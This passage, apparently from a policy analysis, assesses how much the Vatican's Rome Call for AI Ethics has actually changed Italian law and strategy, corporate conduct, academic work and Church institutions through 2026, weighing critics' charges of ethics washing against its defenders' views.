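Some Italian bodies outside the government have been more visible. When Sapienza University of Rome, a public university, joined the Call, it listed a former member of Italy's communications regulator among the people for the occasion. A rector's signature commits the university, not the state that funds it. Confprofessioni, a confederation of professional associations, hosts the brochure edition of the Pontifical Academy for Life's text on its website. This helps publicise the Call but does not make Confprofessioni a signatory.

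Government and Church figures still meet to discuss AI. Radio Radicale's *Pensare in AutonomIA* (2026) records a debate in Rome on 7 July 2026, promoted by a senator from Meloni's party. Butti gave an official greeting, and Paglia, by then the Academy's president emeritus, spoke in the debate. The event shows good relations between Italy and the Vatican, but they would probably have had those without the Rome Call.

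### Benanti's government posts

The most lasting link between the Call and Italian policy is Paolo Benanti. On 5 January 2024 Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for media and publishing, announced that Benanti would chair a government commission on AI (ANSA, *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission*, 2024). The job was narrower than its title suggests, since the commission dealt with AI in the field of information and belonged to the publishing department of the prime minister's office, according to the Pontifical Gregorian University (2024), where Benanti teaches.

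Benanti described the commission's work to the parliamentary committee that oversees the public broadcaster RAI. In the transcript, Commissione parlamentare Vigilanza Rai's *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), he discusses the future of journalists, the finances of publishers, and technology platforms that act like publishers but are not legally treated as such. He said the commission would only describe the situation and the options to politicians. He did not mention the Rome Call, even when a senator asked him how to make algorithms "ethical".

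His answer differed from the idea of computable ethics he had put forward in 2020. He said the role of the ethics of technology is to question a technology so that the people affected can see how it shifts power, not to lay down norms. His example was Robert Moses, the New York planner who, in a well-known but disputed story, built bridges too low for buses so that people without cars could not reach the beach. An engineer could confirm that such a bridge was safe without noticing that it excluded people.

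Benanti was also sceptical about labelling what machines produce. He argued that forgers can get round a watermark and that a company can move to a country with other rules. He preferred to mark work for which a human author or editor takes responsibility. He also suggested that platforms should have to respond quickly when an authority asks them to remove content, as a duty and not as "ethical self-regulation". Six months later he presented the Hiroshima Addendum, which asks for machine-made content to be labelled. This is compatible with his earlier doubts, since one can ask for labels without believing that they will always work. His advice to Parliament went beyond what a voluntary text like the Call can do, because only a state can impose the duty he described.

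He also helped to draft Italy's national strategy for 2024 to 2026, as one of 14 experts listed by AgID (2024), the country's digital agency. The decree of May 2026 puts him on the 13-member committee that is updating the strategy for 2026 to 2028. It identifies him as a professor at the Gregorian and does not mention the RenAIssance Foundation. Members are unpaid and must keep the proceedings confidential, and the committee's mandate ends by 31 January 2027. Benanti may well argue for algorethics in its meetings, but the public will see only the finished strategy, which will also include the views of the 12 other members.

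### The national strategies and the G7

Italy's first opportunity to include the Call in its AI policy was the *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020), published in September, seven months after the signing. Its opening chapter, on guiding principles, lists the policy's sources, including the European Commission's white paper on AI, discussions in the OECD, G7 and G20, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that Italy had just joined. The Call is not among them, although Pisano was still in office. The chapter's stated aim is AI that is human-centred, reliable, transparent and sustainable, which it relates to Italy's constitution and the UN's development goals.

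The strategy's procurement measures do not adopt her plan for suppliers either. They set aside funds for AI products that support sustainability, and they encourage public bodies to use AI in administrative and even judicial work.

The next strategy, AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* (2024), covers research, public administration, businesses and training, and includes a chapter of principles. It appeared in July 2024, a few days after the EU published the AI Act, its law regulating AI. On 14 June, Pope Francis had addressed the G7 summit at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy at Meloni's invitation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 2024-2026 Strategy* links the government's attention to ethical and social questions with that summit.

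The invitation suggests that Meloni's government valued the Vatican's views on AI, and it let the Pope address leaders whose countries, apart from Italy, had not signed the Call. It gave Italy nothing new to do under the Call. Its timing is also little help in understanding the strategy, because the experts had been working since the previous autumn and Benanti was already one of them.

### Law 132 of 2025

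Italy now has a national law on AI, Law 132 of 23 September 2025. Any legislature that regulates AI has to deal with matters such as transparency, discrimination, security and privacy, so some overlap with the Call's six principles is close to inevitable and would not show that the Call had influenced the law. Any shared wording is more likely to come from European texts. The European Commission's experts published ethics guidelines with much the same principles in 2019, a year before the Call, and Italy also has to fit its law to the AI Act.

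Two examples from Italian documents show how little a resemblance can prove. Pisano's plan called for ethical, inclusive and transparent innovation before she had signed anything with the Academy. The Academy used the name "RenAIssance" for its event in February 2020 and later for its foundation, but a group of experts at Italy's economic development ministry (MISE) had already used the same pun. Their *Proposte per una Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019) was subtitled "Verso la RenAIssance" in a draft dated 10 May 2019. The Academy may have borrowed the name, but two groups writing about AI in Italy could easily have thought of it separately.

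A citation of the Call in the law or its parliamentary papers would be better evidence, as would a lawmaker's account of having used the Call, though a citation might be only a courtesy. The strongest evidence would be a provision that has no European model and matches something distinctive in the Call, such as its request for offline services for older people.

The clearest difference between the law and the Call is that the law assigns work to particular bodies. Article 19, which the 2026 decree quotes, makes the prime minister's office responsible for preparing the national AI strategy, in agreement with the national AI authorities. The office must consult the ministers for enterprise, universities and defence, and a committee of ministers must approve the strategy at least every two years. The Call has no such timetable or approval requirement.

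On 10 June 2026 the cabinet approved decrees that give AgID and the national cybersecurity agency central roles in AI governance and set new rules on security, work, schools and damages (Federica Meta, *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, 2026). Eight days later Butti attended the first meeting of the new strategy committee. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* quotes him as saying that the strategy should turn the opportunities in Law 132 and the AI Act into development, trust and responsible innovation.

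## What the Call has changed in practice

Companies' actions are as hard to attribute to the Rome Call as Italy's AI law is. The Call has had an effect if someone changed a product, policy, law or institution and probably would not have done so without it.

Suppose a software company finds that its tool for sorting job applications ranks women below equally qualified men, and postpones the release. The Call deserves the credit if the team's notes from the time show that it checked for bias because the company had just signed the Call, but not if the company was preparing for the EU's AI Act or a journalist had found the fault first, even if the chief executive praises the Call in a speech a year later.

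The clearest effect by this test is the RenAIssance Foundation, which would not exist without the Call. The interfaith signings and the Hiroshima Addendum would not exist without it either. But these are all part of the initiative, which aimed to change how other organisations build and use AI.

### What the companies had already promised

A company's signature is weak evidence of change, because the first companies to sign already had similar principles. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published three days after the signing, pointed out that the Call's values were common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's. Microsoft and IBM also belonged to the Partnership on AI, which had its own principles. Kahn noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were members too.

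The companies also approached the Vatican themselves. Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics* reports that Fabrizio Mastrofini, the Academy's media manager, said before the event that Microsoft and IBM had contacted the Academy because they felt that ethics in technology was becoming more important. Benanti told Tews that at a 2019 papal audience, a technology executive took out a speech by Francis with highlighted passages and said "we are scared too". Companies that seek out the Pope to talk about ethics are probably more worried about it than their rivals. If they also behave better, they may have done so before they signed.

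In its article about joining the Call in April 2024, Cisco lists six principles that already guided its AI work: transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability. It describes them as "largely aligned" with the Call's, which is reasonable. Fairness covers impartiality and most of the website's narrower version of inclusion, and the other principles match almost word for word. A company whose principles already match the Call's can honour it without changing what it does.

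The Call's effect on sales of facial recognition, which it names as a technology that may need regulation, is hard to establish. Kahn reported on the day of the signing that Microsoft had already expressed reservations about facial recognition and said it would never sell it for government surveillance. IBM's John Kelly told the audience in Rome that his company did not "simply hand over our technology to anyone who will pay for it". If either company later refused to sell such a system to a police force, it could therefore be keeping to a position it held before it signed. Connecting the refusal with the Call would require the company's stated reasons or a record of how it decided.

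Cloud computing would be a better test of the Call's influence. In 2020 neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers ran on its servers. Microsoft had also just won a large Pentagon contract, and Kahn thought some of that work might not fit the Vatican's principles. The Call gives little guidance on cloud services. Its responsibility principle originally applied to those who "design and deploy" AI, and a company that only rents out servers could say it does neither. A signatory that cut off a customer for using its servers for surveillance would be going beyond what it promised in 2020, but it might be enforcing its terms of service or responding to staff protests rather than following the Call.

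### The criticisms of 2020

The Next Web accused technology companies of "ethics washing", adopting ethical principles to deflect criticism or regulation without changing what they do. It argued that corporate guidelines usually contain vague promises and no way to enforce them, and it asked for practical mechanisms and independent oversight. It was also skeptical of the Call's request for regulation, which included no mechanisms or restrictions. The Next Web suspected that large technology companies had accepted that rules were coming and wanted to shape them. It compared them to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had publicly asked for more regulation of the industry and suggested what form it should take.

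This is a less flattering explanation of why two AI vendors would sign a request to regulate their own field. It is plausible, but The Next Web had no direct evidence of what IBM or Microsoft intended. If the companies hoped voluntary principles would prevent binding rules, they failed in Europe, where the EU adopted the AI Act four years later. They may have won milder rules than they would otherwise have faced, but that would be hard to prove, as is any good the Call has done.

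Accusing a company of ethics washing is different from saying the Call changed nothing, because ethics washing requires the company to do less than it promised. If Microsoft already followed the six principles when it signed, its signature was redundant but misled nobody. The vaguer the promise, the harder it is to show that a company has broken it.

Kahn expected critics to call the principles vague, impractical and unenforceable. He also described prominent researchers' fear that a duty to explain algorithms would delay useful applications in medicine. A hospital, like the bank with its loan model, might have to give up its most accurate program because nobody can explain how it works. More definite wording would have made the principles less vague but increased this concern.

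Marco Fioretti, the technology writer behind Zona-M, was glad that the Pontifical Academy for Life had taken up the subject, but he could not see who had represented the weak and the underprivileged at a ceremony with executives from two huge corporations. The Academy's text calls it essential for all stakeholders to work together and "for all the needs affected by AI to be represented". In his headline, Fioretti asks whether the Vatican's call for ethics was "only for corporations". That is a little unfair, because a UN agency and an Italian minister also signed, though neither usually represents people such as borrowers whom a bank's software has turned down.

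By 2024 the Call had attracted support from a wider group. Cisco's article mentions Euroconsumers, a consumer rights body, and two healthcare providers, Providence and Somos. These organisations had no part in writing the text they supported. Fioretti argued that in many cases people should first ask whether anyone ought to collect certain data or use AI at all, a question that wider membership does not answer. The six principles are about using AI well, so they offer little to a parent who thinks a school should not scan pupils' faces.

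Patrick Roberts, a political scientist, was more hopeful in RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020). He accepted that the Church cannot regulate anything outside the Vatican, but thought the Call gave "a glimpse" of what governing AI on a much larger scale could mean. He imagined an algorithm that bars a traveller from a plane without explanation. A security guard may not explain either, but Roberts thought many people would find the guard's decision more humane, and American no-fly lists usually allow an appeal. He expected the idea of human dignity to help keep people involved in such decisions.

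The Call's "duty of explanation" addresses a problem close to the traveller's, but the Call does not give her a way to appeal. Roberts looked to software regulation for such protection, through rules that would make an algorithm's decisions visible, alterable or testable. So even on his hopeful reading, much of the Call's value depends on what governments do with the idea.

### An offer of value

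Benanti answered the complaint about enforcement in Cisco's article. The Call is "not about evaluation or compliance", he said, but "an offer of value, for individuals, for companies, for society", which they can take up voluntarily. He compared it to Central Park in New York. The city kept that land from developers, who could have made money from it, and the park now makes the area around it more valuable. He argued that an ethical foundation for AI could likewise bring far greater benefits than pursuing profit alone would.

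The reply answers part of the criticism, since it makes little sense to fault the Call for lacking inspectors if its promoters never meant to inspect anyone. But Central Park is an awkward comparison for a voluntary scheme, because the park exists only as a result of a public authority acquiring the land. If the city had asked each developer to leave a plot empty, some might have agreed, but their neighbours would have built on the rest. A company that gives up a profitable but harmful product faces the same problem if its competitors keep selling theirs.

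Benanti's account also fits poorly with the joining conditions, which require signatories to make concrete commitments and report on their initiatives. If the Call is not about evaluation, it is unclear why the Foundation wants these reports. A company could show an effect in a short report that named a product, what the company changed and when, and why its existing principles had not already led to the change. Cisco's article includes none of this, though Cisco had only just signed and could hardly have had results to report.

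Before it signed the Call, Microsoft said that advice from its AI ethics committee had led it to cut off "significant sales". The Next Web cited this as an example of poor transparency, since readers cannot check the claim without knowing what Microsoft stopped selling, or to whom. Microsoft also credited its own committee, which shows that a signatory could easily do something worthwhile for reasons unrelated to the Call.

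Benanti measures success differently. He told Cisco that the best outcome would be for the Call to become unnecessary, so that "it can disappear and no-one notices it". In 2025 he told Tews that the Call is "like a cultural movement", that its promoters had wanted a cultural effect, and that making it operational in different parts of the world is a very different matter. A cultural movement can matter without producing rules. But people would also fail to notice the Call's disappearance if they had forgotten it. A researcher could distinguish success from forgetting by asking engineers at both signatory and non-signatory companies whether the Call has ever come up when they were designing something.

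AI developers' growing interest in religion may be the kind of cultural effect Benanti meant. A 2026 revision of *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a roundtable where Anthropic and OpenAI, which have not joined the Call, met Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders to look for universal ethical standards. The Call had brought technology companies and clergy together years earlier and may have made such meetings seem more normal. But developers have good reasons of their own to consult religious leaders, because their products reach believers of every kind.

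### From principles to software

The Call's goal of ethics by design depends on engineers being able to turn its principles into working systems. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) finds that this "presents significant challenges". The paper is about recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or post a person sees next. It argues that building ethics into algorithms is necessary but not enough. Engineers need clear moral targets, but people in different cultures would set different ones. There is also no standard way to measure whether a system has become more ethical, so a company could not easily show that its efforts had succeeded.

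Machidon considers a proposal by Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, to build AI around values that most people endorse instead of looking for an objective moral truth. The objection is that societies interpret fairness differently, so a system based on consensus may behave inconsistently from one country to the next. The same objection applies to the Call, because Jewish and Muslim leaders and a chip manufacturer can all sign a principle of impartiality without agreeing on what an impartial news feed would contain.

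The six principles might do little to restrain a designer. A video app, for example, could tell a fifteen-year-old girl why it chose each video, serve boys and girls equally well, have a named manager who answers for it, run without faults and keep her data safe. It could still show her one video after another about self-harm because she keeps watching. Machidon cites a 2023 study in which Amnesty International found something close to this on TikTok, where users who showed an interest in mental health received a disproportionate amount of distressing material. The Call's chapter on ethics forbids using AI to exploit vulnerable people, which ought to rule out such an app, but a designer who worked only from the numbered principles could miss that rule.

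Some remedies are technically simple, such as mixing in more varied or random content or letting people choose how content is ranked. Machidon doubts that social media companies will adopt protective features voluntarily, because they make money by keeping people's attention, and wants the law to require safeguards. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, which will work worst where harmful design is most profitable. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test any signatory's products, so it is evidence that the principles are hard to apply, but not that Microsoft or Cisco has failed to apply them. Its main examples are TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and the Foundation has announced no signature by Google, which owns YouTube, or Meta, which owns Instagram.

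Engineers may do better if someone else does part of the work of translating principles into designs. Conwill and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers with little or no religious affiliation and eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. They gave each person six principles from that teaching, such as solidarity and care for creation, and a list of documented designs for social media and AI systems. Participants picked the designs they thought suited each principle and explained why. The two groups often gave similar answers. Where they differed, the theologians understood the principle more broadly, but the engineers had not necessarily misunderstood it.

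The task was easier than real design work. Earlier researchers had catalogued the designs with Catholic social teaching in mind, so the engineers only had to recognise a match rather than invent a design from the word "solidarity". The study's six principles were also not the Call's. Still, the study suggests that the Foundation could usefully publish a catalogue of designs that would satisfy each of its own principles. For transparency, the catalogue might show three acceptable ways to explain a refused loan and one that is too vague to count.

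### Laws and international agreements

The Call could have changed the conduct of companies that never signed it if it had influenced lawmakers. *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church* (Trębski, 2025) compares the Call with the AI Act and with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted. The three have much in common, but Trębski's account of where the Call's principles came from suggests a reason for the overlap other than the Call's influence.

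According to Trębski, the philosopher Luciano Floridi was directly involved in developing the Call, and his work with Josh Cowls influenced its six principles. Floridi and Cowls had taken four principles from medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) and added "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. The European Commission's expert group, whose work inspired the AI Act, also included explicability among its principles. So the Call and the Act resemble each other partly because both drew on the same earlier discussion. Since Floridi's list included avoiding harm, the Call's drafters probably knew of such a rule and decided to leave it out.

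Unlike the Call, the AI Act also bans specific practices. These include social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, as well as databases of faces gathered indiscriminately from the internet and most software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. A company in Europe that abandons an emotion detector for classrooms therefore has an obvious legal reason to do so, whether or not it has signed the Call.

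Trębski's article wrongly describes the Hiroshima Addendum as a product of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders of the G7 launched in 2023. This mistake would make the Call look more influential than it is, because it implies that seven governments repeated the Call's principles in a document of their own. The Addendum that Trębski cites is the one on the Call's website, which came from the interfaith meeting of 2024. Trębski also cites the Call in support of detailed safeguards for military AI, including kill switches and independent audits, although the Call has no rules on weapons.

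*Moral Authority in a Technological World* (2025), a student essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, argues that the Vatican influences policy gradually, by giving governments a moral framework. It compares the Call to *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, which came out a few months before the Paris climate agreement. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because governments had been negotiating for years by then. The essay concludes that unenforceable commitments have "limited impact" and expresses hope that the Vatican will help bring about a binding agreement on AI.

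### Leo XIV's encyclical and the Vatican commission

*Laudato si'* was an encyclical, a papal letter that forms part of Church teaching. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV published one on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has an authority within the Church that the Call never had. Roberts had suggested in his RAND commentary that the Call's principles could be the starting point for an encyclical, which raises the question of whether they were for this one.

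Conwill and colleagues say that *Magnifica Humanitas* rests on Catholic social teaching, a tradition that took shape during the industrial revolution. Roberts placed the Call in the same tradition, alongside *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers. The Call and *Magnifica Humanitas* would therefore both be concerned with human dignity even if Leo's advisers had never read the Call. Other Vatican texts came between the two, including Francis's peace message on AI for 2024 and *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025.

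A distinctive feature of the Call, such as its list of six principles, would be better evidence that the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* drew on it. The word "algorethics" would not be enough, because Francis had used it in public before anyone signed the Call. The Academy's years of meetings with technology companies may also have shaped the encyclical indirectly, by teaching people in the Vatican how people in the industry think. But the Church's contacts with AI developers no longer depend on the Call. The Church invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak at the encyclical's release, although the Foundation has not announced Anthropic as a signatory.

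Leo had also approved a Vatican commission on AI after an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny on 3 May, as de Carvalho reported in *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI* (2026). The order is dated 12 May, and the Vatican made it public on 16 May, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That dicastery, a Vatican department led by Czerny, coordinates the commission for its first year. The commission has representatives from seven Vatican bodies, according to the Missouri Catholic Conference's *Pope Launches Vatican Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

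The reasons quoted from the order are the recent acceleration in the use of AI, its possible effects on humanity, and the Church's concern for the dignity of every person. These would justify a commission whether or not the Call existed. Leo also gave the coordinating role to Czerny's department rather than to the Academy, which had led the Vatican's best-known work on AI ethics. A department with a broad social remit is a sensible choice to coordinate several others, so the decision need not be a snub to the Academy.

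The commission could still put the Call to practical use. Its job includes the Church's own use of AI, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Vatican needs no company's consent to set rules for its own offices. If a Vatican office used a chatbot to answer letters from the public, the commission could recommend telling people that a machine had replied and naming an official who answers for its mistakes. If the resulting rule cited the Call as its basis, that would be a small but definite effect.

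The July 2026 Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons has a similar name but is a separate document with different organisers. It seeks binding rules, whereas the Call relies on voluntary commitments. The Call will deserve credit for any such rules governments adopt only if their drafters also drew on it.
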